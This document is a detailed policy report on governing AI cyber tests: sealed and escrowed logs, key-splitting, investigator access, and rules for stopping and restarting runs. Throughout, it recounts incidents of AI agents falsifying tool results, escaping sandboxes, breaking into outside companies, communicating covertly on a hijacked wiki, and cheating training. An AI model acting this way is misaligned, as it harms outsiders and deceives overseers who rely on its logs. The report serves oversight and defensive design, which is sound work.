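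The last row in the table describes what happened in July. *The agents used better integrity primitives* proposes that a program outside the agent's control sign the record of each tool call. This would stop an agent from forging entries directly. But the command still runs inside the sandbox, and the program can sign only the result it receives. If the agent changes the result before it reaches the program, the program will put a valid signature on a false result.

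The network tap's separate record can expose some of these cases. Suppose the transcript shows an agent listing the files in a folder, while the tap shows the sandbox sending 500 megabytes to the target at the same time. One record must be wrong or incomplete. The tester would also need a record from the host to catch false results about activity inside the machine.

The comparison has to be automatic and cover every call. If one result in a run of 1,000 tool calls is false, checking 50 calls at random would find it only 5 per cent of the time.

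## Sealed logs and whose consent is needed to record or open them

The log of a cyber test can contain an unreleased model's reasoning, the tester's private questions, working attacks and, if something went wrong, a stranger's personal data. The parties may agree to a test only if they can control who reads all this. One way to give them that control is to seal the log by encrypting it so that nobody can read it without a key. Sealing alone doesn't provide tamper evidence, so a sealed log may lose entries without anybody noticing. Hashing can provide that evidence, but it doesn't restrict who can read the log.

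People sometimes call such arrangements "consent-based logging", a phrase with no settled meaning. It can refer to any rule that requires named parties to agree before someone makes, keeps or opens a record. Publishing the record's contents is a fourth, separate decision.

| Consent to | Example | If a party with a veto refuses | Can the parties change their minds later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The harness may save the model's reasoning | The record never exists | No |
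| Keep | The developer may store the test's inputs for a year | Someone deletes the record | No |
| Open | Investigators may decrypt the log and read it | The log stays sealed | Yes |
| Publish | Investigators may quote the log in a report | Only the investigators know what it contains | Yes, but nobody can take back what is already out |

Agreeing to one of these does not imply agreeing to the next. For example, a tester may let the developer store the questions but not read them.

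The last column is a reason to let almost nobody veto recording, and to negotiate over opening the log instead. A refusal to record or keep a log can't be reversed, and it also affects people who had no part in the decision, such as a company that the agent later attacks. The parties or a court can still overturn a refusal to open one, even years later.

### Whose secrets are in the log

The developer usually has the most to lose. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews what an outside tester could give away. A tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can work out details of its size and design. One who learns where the safety classifiers fail knows how to get past them. Testers who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.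 Even routine details can be sensitive. OpenAI removed details of how often its containers reset from outside investigators' write-up of the July attack on Hugging Face.

The evaluator's main secret is the test. If the questions end up in a later model's training data, that model may answer from memory, and its score would then no longer measure ability. In tests for dangerous abilities, a more worrying problem is that a developer could train the model to refuse or fail those particular questions, so that it looks safe while keeping the ability.

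An agent may also pick up data about people outside the test. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, one model read an individual's personal information and another copied a real company's user data. Nobody could have asked these people for consent beforehand, because nobody expected the agent to reach them. Consent therefore works poorly here, but it is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so a tester may well have another lawful reason to keep evidence of a break-in. The people affected can reasonably ask to be told, to have few people read the record, and to have their details removed from anything published.

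A government may bring classified tests, for instance on nuclear weapons. The questions alone could reveal what the government considers dangerous or where it thinks its defences are weak. The developer's staff might then lack the clearance to read a log of their own model's behaviour.

### The EU Code and zero retention

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter's measure on monitoring models after release lets signatories access, store and analyse outside evaluators' results, but only to assess and reduce serious risks from the model. They may not train their models on the inputs or outputs of those tests unless the evaluators expressly permit it.

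The Code therefore requires the evaluator's consent for training, but not for storage. An evaluator who wants the developer to store nothing has to negotiate that separately. The measure concerns models already on the market, so the parties to a pre-release test would be wise to write their own terms. Under the same measure, a developer's disclosure policy can normally delay the publication of findings by no more than 30 business days. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

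Some evaluators ask for zero retention, an agreement that the developer will delete the test's inputs and outputs as soon as the model has answered. This protects the questions well if the developer keeps its word, but it also leaves the developer with no record to review later. That mattered a great deal in 2026, because testers often discovered what their agents had done long afterward.

| Incident | Approximate delay before the tester found out | Would a log deleted after 30 days still have existed? |
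|---|---|---|
| AISI's agents act against outsiders | 3 days | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 8 days | Yes |
| Claude sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 72 days | No |
| The earliest of Anthropic's first six runs | 3 months | No |
| The early Claude Opus 4.6 run | 7 months | No |

With zero retention, all five answers would be no. Anthropic found its hacking incidents by searching old transcripts, and without those transcripts it would probably never have known about the incidents.

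Under zero retention, the developer keeps no transcript, but the tester's harness can still keep one. That transcript is then the only copy, so if an agent damaged it, there would be nothing to compare it with. It may also contain less detail than the developer's copy would have, with no record of the model's internal activity and sometimes only a summary of its reasoning.

A developer can store a sealed copy of the log, encrypted with a key that somebody else controls. Because the developer cannot read the copy, this protects the test questions almost as well as deleting the text and keeping only a hash. Unlike a hash, the sealed copy can also restore a transcript that the tester has lost.

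### Splitting a key between three holders

Log escrow means keeping a sealed log, or the keys to it, with parties who may open it only on agreed conditions. The simplest version gives the key to one trusted outsider, who could lose it, leak it, or open the log alone.

Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids relying on a single key holder. It divides a key into shares so that a chosen number of them can be used to rebuild it, while any smaller number gives no information about it. In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two of the three shares are enough.

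A small example uses arithmetic modulo 13, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 13. So 15 becomes 2, and −9 becomes 4. Suppose the key is 7. The machine that creates it picks a second number at random, here 4, and uses the two to define a line:

share = 7 + 4x (modulo 13)

Each holder gets the value of the line at a different x.

| Holder | x | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 11 |
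| Evaluator | 2 | 7 + 8 = 15 | 2 |
| Regulator | 3 | 7 + 12 = 19 | 6 |

The key is the value at x = 0, which nobody holds. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out its slope and follow it back to zero:

- The developer and evaluator are one step apart. The slope is 2 − 11 = −9, or 4, and the key is 11 − 4 = 7.
- The evaluator and regulator are also one step apart. The slope is 6 − 2 = 4. Two steps back from the evaluator's share gives 2 − 8 = −6, or 7.
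- The developer and regulator are two steps apart. Their shares differ by 6 − 11 = −5, or 8, so the slope is 8 ÷ 2 = 4, and the key is 11 − 4 = 7.

A single holder learns nothing about the key from their own share. The developer knows that the line passes through 11 at x = 1, but a key of 0 fits that with a slope of 11, a key of 1 fits with a slope of 10, and so on through all 13 possible keys, which are equally likely. Without the modulo, anyone who knew that the slope was positive could tell from a share of 11 that the key was below 11.

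Real keys are very large numbers, and the calculation uses a prime far larger than 13, but the method is the same. Only the key needs splitting, so the encrypted log can be any size. Each holder should have a copy of the log, because a regulator with two shares still can't read it if the developer has the only copy and won't hand it over.

Splitting the key into shares leaves some weaknesses. The machine that creates the key holds all of it and must erase it after handing out the shares. Anyone who combines two shares also has the whole key, so it is better to seal each run with its own key. Investigators who open one run out of 100 then can't read the other 99. Splitting the key also doesn't enforce the agreed conditions for opening a log. If the contract allows opening only after a serious incident, the evaluator and regulator can still open the log without one, and only the contract and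 the prospect of being caught prevent this.

### Who should hold the shares

The best holders are organisations that would not all want the same thing when something goes wrong.

| Holder | Reason to give it a share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Understands the log and can act on it fastest | May be the organisation under investigation |
| Evaluator | Has the skill to interpret a test | Often small, and may depend on the developer for future access |
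| Regulator | Has a public duty and may have legal powers | May lack expertise or jurisdiction |
| Court | Can order a party to comply and hear objections first | Slow, and needs someone to bring a case |

The evaluator METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename (METR, 2026). Only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs. But an evaluator that holds developers' secrets is also a target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026, though only for public models, and that in May others tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. A thief who stole one share of a log's key could not open the log with it, which is a good argument for giving an evaluator a share rather than an open copy of the log.

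The same argument applies more strongly to a regulator. A single agency holding readable logs from every developer would be among the world's most attractive targets.

According to Fortune (2026), the AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. Such a report is the developer's own account, and receiving it is not the same as having access to the log behind it. Common Dreams quotes two experts who say that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists such as METR.

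The scheme can fail unnoticed if one shareholder depends on another. If the evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to win its next contract, the developer in effect controls two of the three shares, and the regulator can never open the log without the developer's approval. A fourth share, held for a court, would fix this because the regulator and the court could open the log together.

### Approving a question instead of opening the log

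Once an escrowed log is opened, the reader sees everything in it. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying data without handing it over, has piloted a method that lets both sides consent to releasing only a specific result. It uses enclaves, the shielded areas of a computer described earlier. The developer loads its model into the enclave, and the evaluator loads its questions. Both sides read and approve the code before the enclave runs it, and the result is released only if both approve that too. One pilot, in 2024, involved Anthropic and AISI and used the old public model GPT-2 and public biology questions in place of real secrets.

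The same idea could work for a sealed log. An investigator might submit a program that counts the outside addresses an agent contacted, and receive only the number. The developer would keep its model's reasoning secret, and the investigator would not have to take the developer's word for the count.

Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves still require all the parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient at large computations. A more basic obstacle is that investigators often don't know what to ask. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve automated searches over their full set of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. Their search for deception did not pick up the false tool results that agents had planted. They came across these while following up that search's findings, and then wrote a new search to look for more. If OpenAI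 had had to approve every search in advance, the investigators would have had to stop and ask just when they had found something new to look for. Approving questions one at a time suits an investigation much less well than a routine check, where everyone knows what counts as a pass.

### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI held the logs itself rather than placing them in escrow, decided who could read them and set the conditions. Access for the METR and Redwood investigation therefore depended almost entirely on OpenAI's consent.

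The investigators' agreement with OpenAI, reached on 29 July 2026, covered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had asked them to add one of these, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-ins, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it had arisen in training.

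The plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises, but the work took six days over three visits because the first sets of data were too incomplete to support firm conclusions.

| Visit | Material | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more, with the full message board arriving late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time for the message board | The transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity |
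| 15–16 August | Nearly 1,200 transcripts, partly overlapping with the earlier ones | Over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board |

OpenAI chose the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The last set covered agents that had used the board and came from a search close to the one the investigators had proposed. The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, but told OpenAI that they could go ahead without it if they described the gaps. OpenAI took that option, saying that it would need substantial extra time to reconstruct everything. That may well be true, because its own investigation was still under way. But the delay mattered, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified tool results. A report written after the second visit would have lacked one of its most important findings.

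They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This meant that nobody could replay the attack with small changes, as Anthropic did with its own incidents, to get evidence that a log cannot provide.

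Reading the transcripts on site also made the report harder to finish, because the investigators could not check doubtful details against them after leaving. They acknowledge this in several places.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, though the investigators could describe the scope and main terms of the agreement. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. OpenAI also limited direct quotation of the models' raw reasoning to thirty snippets. The private version had more than 100, so the published one paraphrases the rest. This weakens a report about motives, because paraphrases contain the investigators' interpretation and readers can't check them against the original words.

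METR has accepted different terms elsewhere, which shows how much room there is to negotiate.

| METR's work | What the developer could do before publication | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation at OpenAI, August | Redact any non-public information | Whether important redactions remained that the text did not describe |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic made no redactions |
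| Review of Anthropic's risk report on automated research, November | Redact any non-public information | The report describes every redaction that was important to the conclusions |

The October terms appear in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The three had agreed to them before Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators. They made minor changes to the review in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions. The November terms, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gave METR an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. This right is easy to grant and valuable, because a reader who knows that a finding rests on hidden evidence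 can at least discount it.

METR got more time and broader access for its investigation of Anthropic's own hacking incidents. The initial term is eight weeks, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it.

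### Was the investigation independent?

Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI that six days of supervised access for investigators the company had picked was no substitute for releasing the logs. His letter objected that the period covered by the access agreement left out both the message boards that agents had used since May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, asked OpenAI whether it had denied the investigators anything they requested. He cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. The agreement covered 18 days, but virtually all the transcripts came from the last seven.

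Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, argues that protecting trade secrets doesn't justify denying outsiders access, since makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also guard their intellectual property and outsiders still get access to those systems. Charnock and colleagues list methods that other industries already use to control such access, including on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts that expire automatically and records of which files a visitor opened.

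Wijk and colleagues anticipated some of this. They took no payment from OpenAI, but used its models for free in the analysis. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims, and they praise OpenAI for being forthcoming and for sharing more data when they asked. In their summary on Redwood Research's website, they call the exercise an excellent precedent.

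The unusually frank admission in the footnote confirms that the developer's power over future access can influence a report even when nobody threatens to use it. But the report also contains findings that OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed, such as the falsified tool results. The criticism is strongest on scope. What the investigators wrote about their seven questions deserves a good deal of trust, but readers can infer very little from their silence on anything else.

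In early September, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also taken over an abandoned German wiki and used it to communicate for weeks. Blumenthal puts the number of posts at nearly 20,000 and cites the researchers who investigated the site, who suggest that OpenAI knew about it by June. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, says that OpenAI chose not to disclose the incident until Reuters made it public. The investigators had not been free to ask whether there was a wider pattern, so a reader of their report could easily have failed to suspect one.

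### An emergency, a refusal and a lost key

Suppose three organisations each hold a share of the key to a sealed log, and at three in the morning an agent breaks into a hospital's network. The hospital needs the log to find out which machines the agent reached and which passwords it took. If each holder independently has an even chance of answering the phone within the hour, a rule that needs two of the three holders will succeed half the time, and a rule that needs all three only one time in eight.

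Escrow is therefore unsuitable for the first hours of an emergency. The tester's monitors should read the activity as it happens, before anyone seals it, and keep a readable copy for a few days. Where the questions are too sensitive for that, the agreement can include an emergency key that one named person may use alone. Using it should automatically alert the other key holders and add an entry to a tamper-evident log, so that the person has to justify it afterwards. The sealed copy is for the slower work of establishing what happened, though even that may be urgent. The AI Act allows two days for reporting the most severe incidents, while the investigators at OpenAI waited 17 days from their arrival for a nearly complete set of transcripts.

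A refusal is harder to deal with, as OpenAI's dispute with Congress shows. Casar asked the company in August to release its logs. OpenAI did not release them, and instead pointed to its own accounts of the incident and the outside investigation. An individual member of Congress can ask a company for documents but cannot compel it to hand them over, so the request went no further. Fortune reports that another congressman, Pat Ryan, complained that OpenAI had refused to say whether it knew of similar cases.

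OpenAI had some good reasons not to publish everything, since the transcripts contain stolen credentials, methods of attack and other companies' private data. But these are weak reasons to stop a qualified inspector from opening the logs. They are even weaker reasons to leave some of Casar's questions unanswered, such as how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, because OpenAI could give that number without releasing any transcripts.

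Under a 2-of-3 scheme, the evaluator and a regulator could have opened the logs without OpenAI's agreement. A developer might accept such a scheme before a test, when it doesn't yet know what the log will contain and wants the evaluator's endorsement, but it has far less reason to accept one afterwards. The parties therefore have to agree on the scheme before the first run, and a developer can decline to be tested on those terms unless a law requires them.

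Losing the key to a sealed log has the same effect as deleting the log. Suppose the key is split among three holders, each with a 5 per cent chance of losing its share over the years and a 5 per cent chance of having it stolen, and that all these events are independent. The number of shares needed to open the log then determines whether it is more likely to become unreadable or to be opened with stolen shares.

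| Shares needed | Chance that nobody can ever open the log | Chance that a thief can open it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three shares guards secrets best, but it carries about a one in seven chance of losing the evidence and gives every holder a veto. The middle row is a reasonable compromise for most tests. A government with classified questions might prefer the bottom row and accept the risk.

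The figures apply only if the holders fail independently, which they won't if all three keep their shares with the same cloud company. A holder that wants to block an investigation can also claim to have lost its share, which is hard to disprove at the time. The agreement should therefore require the holders to open a dummy log together every few months. If a share is missing, the other two holders can rebuild the key and issue three new shares. Until they do, either of them can prevent the log from being opened, and losing one more share would make it permanently impossible to open.

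## Who may change, stop or restart a running test

Whoever holds the key to a sealed log controls what others can learn after a test. Someone also has to decide, while the test is running, whether it should continue and on what terms. This authority consists of four powers, and on many computer clusters a single administrator has all of them.

| Power | Example in a cyber test | Who should hold it | Cost of using it wrongly |
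|---|---|---|---|
| Change the configuration | Install a newer harness | One person proposes, another approves | Scores from before and after may not be comparable |
| Widen access | Let the sandbox contact a package service | Two people, one from outside the testing team | The agent may reach outsiders |
| Stop | Pause one run or end them all | Any authorised person, or a machine | Lost time and computing power |
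| Restart | Continue after an alarm | Two people, who know why the test stopped | The agent may carry on where it left off |

People can easily mistake a configuration change that widens access for a harmless one. An engineer might update a package service without realising that the new version fetches missing items from the internet. A safer rule is to treat every change as widening access unless an automatic comparison shows that the sandbox can't reach anything new.

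Narrowing access is similar to stopping the test, so one person should be able to close a connection immediately. But cutting off something the task needs may lead the agent to look for another route, so it is usually better to pause the run as well.

### Why stopping should be easier than restarting

A mistaken stop wastes time, whereas a mistaken restart can harm people who never agreed to the test. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of a needless pause and H the harm from letting a real escape continue. Pausing is the better choice when

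p × H > (1 − p) × C

If a needless pause costs $20,000 and an escape would do $2 million of damage, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that an alarm is real is above about 1 per cent. A tester with these costs should pause even if 98 out of 100 alarms are false.

The number of people who must agree also matters. Suppose two people are on duty, they judge independently, and each has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a real emergency. The chance that at least one recognises it is 96 per cent, but the chance that both do is only 64 per cent, so requiring both to agree would make a necessary stop much less likely. Requiring both is safer for a restart. If each would wrongly approve a dangerous restart 10 per cent of the time, both would approve it only 1 per cent of the time.

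Guillotine, the hardware proposal described earlier, also requires more administrators to loosen isolation than to tighten it. The US security catalogue NIST SP 800-53 recommends requiring two approvals for sensitive actions, but advises organisations to consider the risk of doing so where public safety may depend on an immediate response.

A machine can stop a run faster than any person. For example, the classifier Anthropic built after the July incidents ends the task before a human sees the alert. The agent should also be able to end its own run, but not anyone else's, because it could use that power to spoil a test.

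### Two approvers and a signed configuration

Separation of duties means dividing a job so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, a researcher writes the network rules and an engineer from another team installs them. Under the two-person rule, two authorised people must approve the same action.

Control CM-5 in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to define, document, approve and enforce limits on who can change a system. An enhancement, CM-5(4), requires two qualified people to approve changes to selected components, and AC-3(2) does the same for selected commands. Testers have to choose these components and commands themselves, and the network rules and the restart command are obvious candidates.

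Since at least 2024, OpenAI has used multi-party approval to control access to sensitive resources. MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes AccessManager, the internal service that required this approval, as part of an architecture meant mainly to protect model weights and algorithms. The article does not mention a similar rule for restarting a test, and a company can guard its weights carefully while letting one person restart a test.

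For a sandboxed test, the two-person rule could work like this:

1. A researcher puts everything that defines the test into one package, including software versions, network rules, permitted targets, time limits and the prompt.
2. Two approvers, at least one from outside the testing team, read what has changed since the last approved version. Each signs the package's hash with a key on a device they carry.
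3. The service that launches tests recalculates the hash and checks that the signatures come from two different people.
4. The service starts the run and rejects any change until the run ends. A new configuration needs new signatures and a new run.

Freezing the configuration also protects the measurement. If someone doubles an agent's time limit halfway through a run, its score reflects neither limit.

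As with attestation, valid signatures do not make the package safe, so testers still have to check the connections before the run starts. The second approval is also worth less if one approver trusts the other too much. In the earlier example, if the second person simply copies the first half the time, the chance that both approve a dangerous restart is

0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055

or 5.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

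Temporary privileges limit what an intruder can do with a stolen password. If 20 administrators have permanent access, an intruder has 14,400 account-hours to exploit in a 30-day month. If they request access only when they need it, and make ten two-hour requests in total that month, there are only 20. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data, and OpenAI has also reduced permanent access in its research environment.

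Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, lets one person act alone when a second can't respond in time. It alerts others immediately, records every command and expires automatically, and someone else then reviews what happened. In a test, this access should cover stopping runs and closing connections but not restarts, because a stopped test can wait for a second approver.

### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

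None of these rules helps if an agent can approve its own request. Agents took over one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July and, according to OpenAI's technical report, also gained access to authentication tokens for the services the company uses to store secrets, manage identities and install new software. An approval system that relied on those services might have accepted a forged approval.

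OpenAI now intends to keep workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. This requires the system that enforces the rules to run on separate machines, with no credentials for it in the sandbox. The harness shouldn't hold them either, since an agent might take it over. The approvers' signing keys are safer on physical devices that require a button press, because an agent that controls the whole cluster still can't press the button.

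A developer's own model might write a change to the sandbox, and another copy of the model might review that change. The two copies are likely to share blind spots, and one of them may later be the model under test. An AI reviewer is therefore useful as an extra check that can reject a change, but should not count as one of the two approvers. Anthropic already runs an automated review of infrastructure code before changes take effect.

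### The decision of 27 June

OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June, an alarm reported scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were misusing the package service, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

One plausible explanation is that finding the source made the alarm seem less serious. For an ordinary security team, tracing strange traffic to an authorised test is often good news, because it rules out an intruder. It is less reassuring when the test involves a capable agent, because the agent itself may be the intruder.

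Stopping the test that day would have given staff time to investigate. The agents had gained administrator access to the package service the evening before, but the first confirmed case of their running their own code on it came on 29 June. Stopping one test would not have closed the route for later agents. Without a stop, the activity continued until the service broke down on 4 July.

Dismissing a serious alarm should take two people, even if one person can stop a test. Dismissing an alarm has the same effect as approving a restart, which also takes two people.

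AISI acted much faster. Within minutes of its alert on the morning of 28 July, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity and found malicious code that the agent had submitted to a real software project. According to AISI, staff then stopped all related tests, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models. All the runs ended within an hour of the alert, including the great majority in which AISI later found nothing wrong.

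The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI's responders, because AISI's staff had evidence that an agent was acting against outsiders, while OpenAI's had seen only activity inside the company's own network. But if staff must have evidence of harm to outsiders before they stop a test, they will often stop it too late.

### Finding everything that has to stop

A run is simple to stop if it consists of one container, but in July OpenAI had to find every test that used the models involved and everything the agents had left behind. Early on 20 July, its responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages.

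OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running that day. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the internal research models, but on 29 July they found another version still in use and shut that down too. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task. Such tools need a complete list of what is running, because a stop command can't reach a run missing from the list.

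Programs that an agent has started on an outsider's machines keep running after the agent's sandbox shuts down. The tester therefore has to warn the outsider, who may be the only one able to stop them.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes two US bills on a compulsory stop button for AI. One would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system to be slowed or shut down, and the other would leave the switch with the companies. Experts doubt that a switch would be enough, because large models run across many data centres, some of which the developer may not control. A sandboxed test is much easier to stop, because the tester can design the stop mechanism before the first run.

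### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI designed an automatic stop, but it failed in September. This happened during training rather than a pre-release test, but the agent worked in a similar sandbox and was supposed to have no live internet access. The agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filtering and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

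Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's incident report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent receives its first answer from the chatbot |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises its highest alert |
| 10:05 | A human reviewer acknowledges the alert |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand |

In August, OpenAI had set a 30-minute limit for alerts of this kind. It expects the teams it pages to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within that time that the alarm is false. Counting from the alert, they should have paused the run by 10:32, but it continued for about two hours after that.

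Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. People may have taken the lack of an automatic stop as a sign that no action was needed. A display that distinguished "no stop ordered" from "stop ordered but not confirmed" would have made that mistake less likely.

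OpenAI had also been working on a system to end tests automatically if the people it paged did not respond. It might not have helped, because someone acknowledged this alert within three minutes. If an acknowledgement counts as a response, it cancels the automatic stop before anyone has decided whether the alarm is false. Only a recorded decision that the alarm is false should cancel the automatic stop.

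According to Business Standard, OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe enough to run, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the second held. An alert came 12 minutes after the agent first reached the internet, though it protected nobody until someone acted on it.

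The agent did little with the extra time. After the chatbot correctly named the capital of France, the agent sent it 18 more questions, most of them containing clues from its task. OpenAI considered the incident much less serious than the earlier ones, but an agent attacking a company could have done far more in two and a half hours.

Even 30 minutes can be too long. On 11 July, one of OpenAI's agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 4:35, and by 5:04 credentials for Hugging Face's live systems were on the agents' message board. If an alert had come at the moment of the upload, teams following the August rule could still have been discussing it when the credentials appeared. OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring finds something concerning, so the whole process can take an hour.

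OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That warning would have been valuable, but staff did receive a timely alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

### Making a run stop when the controls fail

An automatic stop that has to send a command can fail and leave the test running, so a design that requires continuing permission is safer. For example, a network gateway might let a sandbox's traffic through only while the gateway holds a five-minute permit, which a separate control service renews as long as no serious alert is open. If that service crashes, the permit expires and the traffic stops. The administrators' console in Guillotine works the same way, and the system goes offline if the regular signals stop.

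This design makes the control service a single point of failure for the tests. If it goes down for an hour, every run loses its connections, including its connection to the model. That interruption is acceptable in a dangerous test, provided the harness can save each run and continue it later.

Testers also need to rehearse the stop. Stan reports that the executive order that California's governor signed on 18 September calls for regular checks that a kill switch works. A few checks do not prove much. If a stop fails 5 per cent of the time, the chance that it works 59 times in a row is

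0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

so a tester needs about 59 successful rehearsals to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. Automatic rehearsals with planted alarms would make that affordable. They should use the same commands and staff as a real alarm, because the September failure involved both a machine and the people who were waiting for it.

### What should come before a restart

OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows the danger of assuming that a repair is enough. Engineers had blocked the flaw they knew about in the package service, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

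The leaders handling the response did not know how significant the agents' message board was, so a second signature from the same group might have made no difference. The second approver needs different knowledge and could, for example, come from the team that studies the model's behaviour. OpenAI's new response plan will specify which teams must take part and who may pause work or approve restoring it.

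Before a restart, the approvers should be able to explain why the agent behaved as it did and say whether the next run will face the same conditions. Rebuilding the package service in July gave the agents a clean environment, but it did not remove what the model had learned in training while the old routes were open.

For a training run, the approvers also have to choose where to restart. In February, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to cheat its training process, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared. After the September incident, OpenAI abandoned the whole run, even though its training signals had correctly penalised the behaviour. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company planned a new run with further alignment improvements.

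On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It would end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which people or AI agents attack a system to find its weaknesses. It resumed on 1 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few connections for authentication, logging and performance measurements, and that the attacking agents found flaws in almost all of these services.

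This standard was much more demanding than the one in July. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026), OpenAI says that the attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a route that the monitors would notice, as happened on 20 September. A restart on this basis relies on a person or an automatic system stopping the run when the monitors raise an alert, so the approvers should also require a successful test of the stop.

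Restarting a run and widening its internet access can be separate decisions. OpenAI resumed training without live internet access and gave its agents a stored copy of the web. It plans to keep this arrangement until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe those improvements. Without stated criteria, whoever later approves wider access will have to set them while others wait for the decision.

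### False alarms and slow repairs

Infobae points out that an automatic brake also responds to false alarms, while one that waits for a person is only as fast as that person. Pausing a run instead of ending it reduces the time lost to false alarms. If a test has 10,000 runs of ten hours each, and 100 false alarms each pause a run for half an hour, the test loses 50 of its 100,000 hours, or 0.05 per cent. Ending and repeating those runs could waste up to 1,000 hours, or 1 per cent.

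Some runs cannot be resumed after a pause, because the target may shut down on a timer, as one of Anthropic's did, or a connection may drop. Pausing can also be more disruptive in training, where other work may have to wait for the paused run's results.

False alarms take up the approvers' time as well. If two people spend ten minutes dismissing each alarm, 100 alarms take about 33 hours of work. After dozens of false alarms, approvers may stop reading carefully. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Requiring two people only for alarms about a critical boundary would keep the number of joint decisions manageable.

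A frozen configuration can delay repairs. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat, and reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them. Every repaired environment needed new certification before it could be used in another training run.

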